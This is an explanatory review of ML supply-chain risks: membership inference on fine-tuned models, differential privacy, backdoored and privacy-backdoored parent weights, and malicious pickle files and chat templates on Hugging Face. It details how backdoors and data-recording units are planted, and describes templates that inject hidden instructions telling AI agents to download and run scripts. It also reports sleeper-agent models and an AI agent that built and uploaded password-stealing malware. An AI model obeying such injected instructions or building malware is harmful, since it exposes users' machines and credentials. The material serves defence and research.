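*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the adversary can read the derived model's internal features, as a partner with the weights could. The attack compares these features with those of a shadow model trained without the parent. For classifiers derived from one ImageNet parent, its accuracy was 58.1% when the derived task was CIFAR-100, 63.2% for flowers and 72.8% for cats and dogs. Freezing more of the parent raised the attack's accuracy on cats and dogs from 63.7% to 80.9%.

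These results are harder to interpret than those of Abascal and colleagues. The attack learns what non-members look like from images of random noise, which differ from photographs in many ways unrelated to membership. The study also reports overall accuracy but not how many members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate. But both studies found more leakage when the derived model kept more of the parent, as one would expect from W = W₀ + ΔW.

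### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D be a dataset with a particular patient's record and D′ the same dataset without it. Training is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes E,

Pr[training on D gives a model in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in E] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance, often 0.00001. To achieve this, the developer calculates each record's effect on the weights at every training step, shrinks any effect above a fixed limit, adds the effects together and adds random noise.

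The guarantee also limits every membership test, whether or not it uses the parent:

share of members detected ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate, no attack can detect more than about 2.7% of members. With ε = 10 and the same false-positive rate, there is no guarantee, because e^ε is about 22,000 and the limit is far above 100%.

Ran and colleagues adapted Llama 2 with LoRA at three values of ε, then measured the protection and the model's loss at each. The loss is the model's average error per token on new text, so lower is better.

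| ε | Loss on news | Loss on conversations | Loss on medical questions | Best attack's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.098 | 1.041 | 0.950 | 0.721 to 0.775 |
| 10 | 1.223 | 1.080 | 1.090 | 0.525 to 0.539 |
| 1 | 1.256 | 1.093 | 1.134 | 0.515 to 0.527 |
| 0.1 | 1.969 | 1.255 | 1.473 | 0.510 to 0.531 |

Even ε = 10, which gives a very weak formal guarantee, reduced the attacks to little better than guessing. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell by 4% to 13% at ε = 10, and by 19% to 58% at ε = 0.1. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long.

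Ran and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy and the longer training make the method impractical. That seems too strong for ε = 10, since a hospital might accept both to protect its patients. Starting from a good parent probably helps, because the noise affects only the fine-tuning. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used differential privacy to train a small language model from scratch on one dataset, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 13%, even with ε = 111.

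Simpler defences give no guarantee. Dropout, which switches off a random share of a model's units at each training step, reduced the best AUC on news by 0.154 at a share of 95%, with little loss of quality. Leaving two vulnerable kinds of layer out of the LoRA training brought the AUC down to between 0.620 and 0.654 on the three datasets, but somewhat reduced medical performance. Ran and colleagues tested both defences against attacks that predate Ilić and colleagues' stronger one, so a developer should test them against the stronger attack before relying on them.

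### Why private fine-tuning does not protect the parent's data

Differentially private fine-tuning adds noise only while the model learns from the new records. The parent's weights, and any traces of its pre-training data in them, are already fixed by then. Abascal and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a CIFAR-100 model with ε = 0.5. Their attack still detected 10.7% of the members of the parent's training set at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16.1% without differential privacy. The parent's owner would have to use differential privacy during pre-training to protect those records.

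The gap also affects people whose records are in both datasets, such as a patient who moves from the hospital that trained the parent to the one that fine-tunes it. Abascal and colleagues included about 1,000 pictures in both stages and fine-tuned with ε = 0.5. Their attack detected 8.5% of these pictures at a 1% false positive rate. If the privacy guarantee had covered the whole training process, no attack could have detected more than 1.7% at that rate. The guarantee held, but it covers only what fine-tuning adds, and a patient told that the model was differentially private would probably expect more protection.

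## Parent models with tampered weights

A supplier can deliberately add weaknesses to a parent model, whereas an adversary who only reads the model depends on those its maker left by accident. Fine-tuning often leaves the added weaknesses in place. Some tampered parents make derived models give wrong answers in response to a trigger, and others make them leak their private fine-tuning data.

A supplier of tampered weights first has to get somebody to use them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PreCurious*, suggest publishing the weights under a name that differs from a popular model's by one typo, or breaking into a repository and replacing the genuine weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, suggest that a supplier could offer a copy of well-known weights or a version specialised for some field. Neither would look unusual on Hugging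 Face, where many of the most downloaded files are repackaged copies of other people's models.

### BadNets and frozen layers

A backdoor makes a model behave in a way its supplier chose whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a mark on a picture. In 2017 Gu and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning the training data. They added the trigger to copies of some training pictures, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on them along with the originals. Their first network classified handwritten digits, and one trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. In attacks meant to turn one particular digit into another, the network misclassified the marked digits as intended more than 99% of the time. Its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a developer who tested it only on those would not have noticed the backdoor.

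The researchers then tampered with a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. Each backdoored network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

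One experiment tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. A model trained to mislabel any marked traffic sign was adapted to Swedish signs, which fall into five categories. The layers that pick out shapes were frozen, and the three layers above them were retrained from scratch on clean pictures.

| Parent of the Swedish network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
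| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Tampered | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Tampered, trigger signal multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Tampered, trigger signal multiplied by 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the last frozen layer that respond only to the trigger. These units still responded in the Swedish network because they had not been retrained. The new layers above them were trained without the trigger, so the signal disrupted the network's answers without steering them towards a chosen one. Strengthening the signal caused more errors on signs with the trigger, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, which a careful developer might notice.

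### Surviving full fine-tuning

Freezing the layers that detect the trigger makes survival easy. Kurita and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the developer retrains every weight of the language model BERT. Let g₁ be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and g₂ the gradient of the developer's own loss. One small training step of size η changes the backdoor's loss by about

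−η (g₁ · g₂).

If g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (3, −2), their dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so the developer's training raises the backdoor's loss by η and weakens the backdoor. If g₂ were (3, −1), the product would be +1 and the training would strengthen the backdoor. The researchers therefore trained the parent with a penalty for negative products. They could estimate g₂ well enough from public data for a similar task, so they didn't need the developer's data.

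The researchers also chose rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that seldom appears in the data. Before training the backdoor, they replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest the answer they wanted.

When a trigger was inserted, the model classified nearly all negative film reviews as positive, even if the researchers had prepared the parent using reviews from Yelp or Amazon. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.2% to 92.4%, compared with 92.9% with an untampered parent. The attack also got 97% to 100% of toxic comments past a filter. It worked on only about 60% of spam messages, probably because spam contains so many other signs that it is spam. When the researchers prepared the parent using a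 different spam collection, the filter's score on ordinary email fell from 99.0 to 68.8, a drop any developer would notice.

The attack's success also depended on the developer's training settings, which a supplier can't control. The original settings were a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.00002 and batches of 32 texts. With a rate of 0.00005 and batches of eight, the attack flipped only 50% to 63% of film reviews.

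Triggers can be real names as well as nonsense. Another test used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the backdoor still caused every negative review to be classified as positive. A company could use such a parent model to make sentiment classifiers count criticism of the company as praise.

### Backdoors for tasks the supplier cannot foresee

In Kurita and colleagues' attack, the supplier has to guess what the developer will use the model for. Shen, Ji and colleagues removed this requirement in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). A text classifier built on BERT usually passes one list of 768 numbers from BERT to a new output layer. They trained BERT to produce a fixed list, such as all ones, for any text containing the trigger. For text without the trigger, they trained it to match the output of an unmodified copy of BERT, so that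 it stayed useful.

As with the fingerprints described earlier, any given output layer gives the same answer to inputs with the same features. All texts with the trigger therefore get one label, but the supplier doesn't know which. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers that produce opposing lists of feature values. Suppose a classifier with two features calls a review positive when 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 is above zero. A trigger that produces (1, 1) scores 1.5, so every review containing it is labeled positive, while one that produces (−1, −1) scores −0.5, so every review containing it is labeled negative. With eight triggers, the researchers could force 95% of the labels on average in a news task with four topics, but only 68% in a task with nine classes.

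In one comparison, a single trigger at the start of a text changed the classifier's answer 78.3% of the time, against 31% to 36% for versions of an earlier method. Triggers had less effect in longer texts. A short trigger had to appear only once or twice in a typical review, but about five or six times in an email of several hundred words, where a reader might notice it.

### Evidence from newer models

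BERT dates from 2018, and models of the size developers now adapt have received less testing of this kind. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, showed in a laboratory that an open language model working as an agent can carry hidden harmful behaviour in its weights. They cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained chatbots to misbehave when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. The behaviour persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training intended to make the models safe.

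This is good evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from a large language model. It is less clear how often a backdoor would survive a customer's fine-tuning for a different task. Raising the learning rate alone cut the success rate of Kurita and colleagues' attack on film reviews from 100% to 65%. LoRA probably preserves backdoors better than full fine-tuning because it changes the parent model less.

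### A planted unit that records one example

A tampered parent can also attack the developer's training data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, found a way to make fine-tuning copy individual training examples into the weights. They start with one unit of a network, which computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

from its input x. Here w is a list of weights and b is a single number called the bias. The supplier sets both so that the unit stays at zero for nearly every input. When some training example does activate it, let g be the rate at which the model's error rises as h rises. A training step of size η then makes these changes:

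change in w = −ηg × x

change in b = −ηg

The weights change by the input x multiplied by −ηg, and the bias changes by −ηg. The supplier can recover x exactly by dividing the weight change by the bias change, without knowing η or g.

Suppose x = (2, −1), w = (1, 1) and b = −0.5. The unit computes 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is active. If g = 4 and η = 0.5, then ηg = 2.

| | Before | After the step | Change |
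|---|---|---|---|
| w | (1, 1) | (−3, 3) | (−4, 2) |
| b | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

The supplier knows the values before the step because it chose them, and it reads the values after the step from the finished model. Dividing (−4, 2) by −2 gives (2, −1).

This only works if later examples don't overwrite the record, so the unit has to switch itself off. For any later input x′, the step lowers the value of w · x′ + b by

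ηg (x · x′ + 1).

If the same example appears again, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2 × (5 + 1) = −11.5. The unit then outputs zero and so gets no further changes. But for x′ = (−1, 1), the expression in brackets is −2 and the value rises from −0.5 to 3.5, which switches the unit on. Feng and Tramèr avoid this by scaling inputs to between 0 and 1, so that the expression in brackets is always positive.

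The factor g must also be positive and large. The researchers connect the unit to the rest of the network through a very large weight, which makes the model give an almost random answer whenever the unit activates. That answer is usually wrong, so the unit increases the error and g is positive. The method fails about 1% of the time with 100 possible answers, but half the time with two, unless the supplier also controls the output layer.

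The method also fails when two examples activate the unit in the same step. If (2, −1) and (0, 3) activate it equally strongly, the ratio gives their average, (1, 1), instead of either example. The researchers therefore set the bias so that about one example in a thousand activates each unit, which is an average of 0.13 activations per unit in a batch of 128 pictures.

### Pictures and questions recovered from the weights

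Feng and Tramèr built such units into BERT and a vision transformer. To capture whole sentences, they planted groups of units that activate together, with each unit capturing the word at one position. They fine-tuned BERT on short questions and recovered some word for word, including "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Other recovered questions ended in stray fragments or were mixed together. From the vision model, they recovered small, recognisable grey pictures. They report recovering dozens of examples across their tests, from training sets of thousands.

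The backdoor left the vision transformer only eight of its twelve blocks for ordinary work, and the model's accuracy on a collection of everyday objects was 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original. A supplier could hide the loss by starting from a larger model. Fine-tuning can also break down when a unit fails to switch off, and the published results come from runs where it didn't.

The adversary needs the derived model's weights to read the captured examples from a transformer, so a hospital that offers only a query service is much safer from this attack. However, the researchers recovered a training image from a simple three-layer network using fewer than 10,000 queries.

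The experiments assumed full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. LoRA would freeze the planted weights, so the attack would need a different design, which Feng and Tramèr left for later work. Many developers train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and Adam scales the change to each weight separately. The ratio for x = (2, −1) would then be close to (1, −1), which preserves the signs of the entries but not their sizes. The attack is therefore a serious warning about full fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that every common way of adapting a parent model leaks records like this.

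### Loose differential privacy under an untrusted parent

Differential privacy's guarantee covers the worst case, in which only one record moves a particular weight and the adversary sees every training step. Many developers assume that real attacks are much weaker and accept a large ε. Feng and Tramèr mention one production system with ε above 8.

A supplier can create something close to the worst case by building a unit that responds strongly to one chosen record and to no other. If the developer trains on that record, almost all of its permitted effect falls on a few weights that the supplier knows. Other records don't change those weights, so only the noise obscures the effect. The supplier doesn't need to watch the training. They can query the model with the chosen record before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores.

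Feng and Tramèr calculated that this attack achieves 64% to 73% of the leakage that the guarantee allows. At ε = 8, it achieves about 5.8, or 72%. A suitably strict test would then flag the record e^5.8 ≈ 330 times as often when it was in the data as when it wasn't. At ε = 1, the attack achieves 0.64, and the test would flag the record about 1.9 times as often.

The privacy guarantee therefore holds, but a loose guarantee permits a great deal of leakage. The attacks on Llama 2 described earlier did little better than guessing at ε = 10, but that is reassuring only if the parent's weights have not been tampered with. These calculations are for small image classifiers with a frozen backbone, and the supplier must already have the record in question. A developer who distrusts the parent should still choose ε for the worst case.

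### Parents that make membership easier to detect

A simpler kind of tampering strengthens the membership tests that work on ordinary fine-tuned models. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) train a language model to memorise a list of records that the supplier wants to check, then publish it. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of any listed records that are in the developer's data. The model partly forgets the others, which makes members easier to tell from non-members. For CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, they do the opposite and make the parent unusually bad at the chosen pictures, so that only training on a picture would repair the fault.

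The table shows how many members the test detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.

| Parent and records | Fine-tuning | Ordinary parent | Tampered parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, personal details | Full | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details | LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details | LoRA on a 4-bit parent | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented diagnoses | Full | 2.4% | 93.3% |
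| CLIP, photographs | Full | 18.8% | 50.3% |

The language-model figures probably overstate the danger for a record that appears once, because the researchers put ten copies of each personal record into the fine-tuning data. The main GPT-Neo model had only 125 million weights, though the attack also worked on versions with up to 2.7 billion. But tampering also exposed records that the supplier hadn't chosen, and the test detected 66.4% of other records of the same kind.

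A developer would have had little reason to suspect tampering. After full fine-tuning, GPT-Neo's loss on ordinary text was 3.19 whether it started from the original or the tampered weights. Before fine-tuning, the tampered ClinicalBERT even had a lower loss on medical notes than the original, at 1.42 compared with 5.01.

In PreCurious, a method from Liu and colleagues, the supplier needs only some data similar to the developer's, not a list of records. The method relies on a model memorising more as training continues. If developers are likely to train for a fixed number of passes, the supplier first trains the parent on the similar data so that memorisation starts sooner. If they are likely to stop once the model stops improving, the supplier publishes a parent that takes longer to reach that point. On the model's page, the supplier can also recommend a stopping rule and a fine-tuning method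 that suit the attack but look like ordinary advice.

Liu and colleagues report their results at a strict false-positive rate of 0.01%. When the parent was their tampered model instead of ordinary GPT-2, the share of members detected rose from 0.52% to 68.33% on medical abstracts and from 2.58% to 92.84% on a standard collection of English text. It rose only from 0.30% to 2.40% on emails from the energy company Enron, so the benefit to the supplier depends heavily on the data.

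They also tried to recover email addresses from a model fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 0.05, a very strict setting. The supplier had a copy of the emails with the addresses removed. They recovered three addresses with their tampered parent and none with an honest one. Three addresses are weak evidence that strict differential privacy fails. The guarantee limits what the model learns from any one record, and an address that appears in many emails can influence the model much more. The result is better evidence against publishing a dataset with the names removed and then training on the original, because an attacker can use the remaining text to search for what was removed.

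### Parents that reveal who is in the data

In property inference, an adversary tries to learn whether a classifier's training data contains any pictures of a particular person or group, without having a specific picture to test. It works poorly on classifiers built on ordinary parent models, but Tian, Suya and colleagues showed in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) that a supplier can design a parent that makes it more effective.

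One attack relies on the same rule as Feng and Tramèr's, that a weight changes in proportion to the input it receives. Suppose a parent model computes a feature that is zero for everybody except one person. If the developer freezes the backbone and trains new layers on top, the weights attached to that feature change only if the training data includes that person. An adversary with the finished weights can check whether they changed, and one with only query access can train a classifier to recognise the effect on the model's answers.

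The researchers tested classifiers of gender, smiling and age, each trained on 10,000 pictures. When ten of those pictures showed the target person or group, the best test for detecting their presence had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.59 with an ordinary parent, which is close to guessing, and between 0.89 and 1.0 with a tampered one. Tampering reduced accuracy on the intended task by less than one percentage point. Adversaries who could only query the classifier needed about 50 target pictures in the training set to get an AUC above 0.9.

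### Laboratory demonstrations and real victims

All of these are experiments, and none involved an unwitting victim. Shen and colleagues came closest to a real attack when they uploaded their tampered model to Hugging Face and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat. They had also tested a backdoored model that another research team had uploaded there. These uploads show that tampered parent models can reach a public page, but not that criminals use them.

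Most confirmed malicious uploads to model hubs have hidden ordinary code in the files. Such code is easier to write than a backdoor in the weights, and it runs as soon as somebody opens the file. Nguyen and colleagues found no backdoors among the flagged models they examined, but scanners look for code, and tampered weights contain none. A developer whose classifier misjudges a few inputs carrying an attacker's mark would also probably take the mistakes for ordinary errors. The lack of known victims suggests that weight tampering is rare but doesn't establish it.

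### Detection, retraining and pruning

Testing a parent on ordinary data detects a backdoor only if the tests include the trigger or the tampering has visibly damaged the model. Kurita and colleagues searched for triggers by inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and counting how often the model's answer changed. Rare words that changed nearly every answer stood out in the sentiment and toxicity models, but less so in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker. This search assumes that the trigger is one word and that the developer knows which task to test. A two-word trigger would be much harder to find, because the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary make some 450 million pairs.

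Tian and colleagues looked for unusual features instead. Their first tampered parents produced far too many zeros, and standard outlier detection methods found over 80% of the target pictures in most of the gender and smile tests. The researchers then redesigned the attack so that the telltale features were active for everyone but stronger for the target. In nearly every setting, the same methods now found fewer than 10% of the target pictures. The redesigned attack was less sensitive, needing 50 or more target pictures to work well in the gender task. Outlier detection can therefore force a supplier to accept a weaker attack, but a clean result doesn't prove that the parent is untampered.

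Retraining works as a defense only if the developer's data changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Large training steps helped against Kurita and colleagues' attack, though they lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by about two points. Retraining does much less if the developer freezes the layers involved, as with the Swedish traffic signs, or if the trigger never occurs in the new data. It is the wrong remedy for a privacy backdoor, because fine-tuning on private records causes the leak. Once Feng and Tramèr's unit has recorded an example and switched off, further training leaves the record in place.

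Pruning removes units that do nothing on ordinary inputs, on the assumption that a backdoor has units of its own. Gu and colleagues' networks did have such units. It should also work against a unit that activates for one example in a thousand, if the developer prunes before fine-tuning. Over a sample of 500 ordinary pictures, that unit would stay silent with a probability of

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%,

and the developer would then probably remove it as useless. A supplier who expects pruning can spread the backdoor over units that the model needs for ordinary work, and removing those would damage the model. Kurita and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such defences cost accuracy or failed.

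A fingerprint check tests whether a downloaded file is identical to the publisher's, so it detects altered or replaced files even if the developer doesn't understand the weights. It protects the developer only if the publisher is honest and the fingerprint came from somewhere the adversary couldn't change. Developers can also fine-tune a trusted parent on the same data and compare how much the two fine-tuned models memorise, but anyone who has a suitable trusted parent would do better to use it.

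## Malicious code in model files, and how files are checked

Some model files contain code that runs when software opens the file, so a supplier can attack the developer's computer without altering any weights. The code has the same access as the developer, which often includes private training data and the access tokens for other models.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's standard way of saving an object. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, such as creating an empty table and filling it with numbers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the risky instructions, which can fetch any function installed on the computer, call it with inputs from the file, or alter existing objects. A harmless model file may need these instructions to rebuild the model's layers, but a malicious file can use them to run system commands while it is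 loading, before anyone uses the model.

Pickle remains common even though its danger is well known. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

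A restricted loader makes pickle safer by blocking any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, has done this by default since version 2.6. But some harmless models no longer load. PickleBall, another restricted loader, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file contains an index of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no instructions, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. Düzgün explains that the listed blocks must also fill the file exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

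But the same repository may still contain Python code, a configuration file and a chat template, and attackers have used all three. The format also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights.

### Custom code and stolen credentials

Some models need Python code from their own repository. When a developer loads one with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, the library should stop with an error and prompt the developer to read the code. If the developer loads the model again with the trust_remote_code setting on, the publisher's code runs with the developer's full access.

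ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that used this route, which the security company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. An account had published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program could start from the custom code, pickle files or the chat template. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files, and Transformers blocks the template by running it in a sandbox, but some other software that serves models does not. Nothing blocks the custom code once the developer has switched on the setting that allows it.

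JFrog concluded that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run stole and published the agent's own keys. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, because this program sent what it stole to a Hugging Face repository.

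Some attackers persuade people to run a malicious script. In May 2026, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word. Its loading script fetched data-stealing malware on Windows computers, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The repository was among Hugging Face's top trending models and showed more than 200,000 downloads before its removal, though many of them may have been automated. In October, Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reported fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency, including a popular one that contained no neural network.

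### Chat templates and the Malspark scan

A GGUF file stores its weights as plain data, like a safetensors file, but it usually also includes a chat template. The template is a program that normally runs in a restricted environment, where it can't reach the rest of the computer. Even inside that environment, a malicious template can add instructions to the conversation that are hidden from the user.

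Düzgün found attackers doing this in the 26 November 2026 scan of Hugging Face that the security project Malspark published. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models doesn't read. At first, nothing in the files would have started the program. On 26 November the account changed both templates so that the models began every reply with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would unpack the program, which steals passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency.

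A second account, timdedid, published three models aimed at AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

Loading any of the five models does not by itself run anything harmful, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November. The total reached 2,807 the next day, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026), and Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. The title of the Malspark analysis refers to more than 2,400 victims, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026)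 notes that a download count is not a count of people and that the number of infected computers is unknown.

### Why five is a lower bound

Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories on the hub that day as 226,310. The five malicious ones therefore made up

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 0.002%,

or about one in 45,000. A person who picks a GGUF model at random is very unlikely to get one of them, but people search for particular models, and all five were advertised as "uncensored" versions of the kind that many hobbyists look for.

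The true number of malicious repositories is probably higher. The scan counted only repositories online on one day, so it missed the 13 that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. On 25 November, the Mir2k templates were still clean, so a check of the templates alone would have passed both models. The scan also covered only one hub. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where it had 173 downloads.

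Results also depend on what a scan counts as malicious. *Canary*, an undated scan of 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 malicious templates. It looks for any template that secretly changes the model's output, including by suppressing content, so it may count some that Düzgün would not.

Templates are easier to check than weights because a programmer can read them. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports that Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantized models in January 2026 but only around 2,600 distinct templates. A small team could read that many, but they would have to read the template in the downloaded file. A repository can show a clean template online while the download contains a different one, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Developers can also set their software to use a template they have already reviewed instead of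 the one in the file.

### Loaders that failed to enforce their safeguards

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tests two alternatives to pickle that their makers presented as safer. One is the file format of Keras, a neural network library with a setting called safe mode. The other is Skops, a format for simpler statistical models. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format that contains only data. But the library then builds Python objects from that description, and if it doesn't check the names in the text strictly enough, the file can make it call a dangerous function. The paper reports six flaws that each let a model file run any code its maker chose.

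Researchers found similar flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries in 2026. In June, Pluto Security disclosed that a model's configuration file could make Transformers run an attacker's code even with trust_remote_code switched off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) gives a narrower range of 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw, affecting LightGlue models, in which the library took the trust_remote_code setting from the untrusted configuration file instead of from the developer.

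Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, has about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found that it checked for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one, so code that the check had missed could still run. In one version of the attack, a publisher changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. This would seldom work against a particular developer, but a publisher with thousands of daily downloads could succeed against a few.

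| Library | Weakness | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Three ways around safe mode | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | Incomplete checks (two flaws) and an unannounced switch to pickle | 0.13.0 |
| Diffusers | Custom code that the check missed | 0.38.0 |
| Transformers | Configuration file runs an attacker's code | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers | LightGlue configuration overrides the developer's setting | Unconfirmed; reported in 5.2.0 |
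| Transformers | Library may fetch newer code than the developer approved | Acknowledged by Hugging Face, with no fix reported in July 2026 |

These fixes protect only people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones, even after an important security update. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a reliable barrier, because "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras developers nevertheless fixed the last flaw.

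The word "safe" may encourage carelessness. In a small study, Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would feel running short pieces of code. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people who worried that the model might run harmful code fell from 44 to eight.

### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

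A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners for pickle files check which functions the file refers to. Some look for functions on a forbidden list, but an attacker may find a dangerous function that isn't on it. ReversingLabs says researchers at Checkmarx did this with the list in PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses. Other scanners flag every function outside an approved list, which catches more attacks but also flags many harmless models.

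Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. With the company's permission, they uploaded working examples of their six attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three "Unsafe" and left one in a queue. It labelled the other two "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate for those two. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

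Qin and colleagues compared three pickle scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.2 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.2 |
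| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.2 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 |

A scanner with a high rate of false alarms is hard to use when nearly all files are harmless, because developers who see many warnings soon learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories described above. If all of them were harmless, PickleScan would flag about 2,700 at the rate in the table, and DITTO would flag about 67.

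Hugging Face had labelled 21 of those files unsafe, and the researchers found no malicious behaviour in any of them. The label may still have been right about other files, because Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them, which leaves the false alarms behind. Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, which use a general-purpose Python function that looks up part of an object. An attacker could misuse the same function. YOLO11, one of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced, is probably a false alarm of this kind.

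DITTO avoids many such mistakes by examining how the file uses each function. It follows the pickle instructions in a simulation that records the risky steps without carrying them out. It then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record from 2,995 entries to 404 on average. From the remaining entries, it uses a language model to determine whether the file only rebuilds a neural network or does something else, such as running a system command.

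The results depend heavily on which language model does this. With DeepSeek's V4 Flash, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files. With OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes at all. The test set is also too small to establish that DITTO never misses anything. A scanner that misses 3% of malicious files would still catch all 92 with a probability of

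0.97⁹² ≈ 6%.

An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues say a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. DITTO also covers only pickle files, so it would not have examined the templates in the Malspark scan.

### Checksums and pinned versions

A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. To check a download, a developer computes its hash and compares it with the one the publisher listed. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match means the files are identical.

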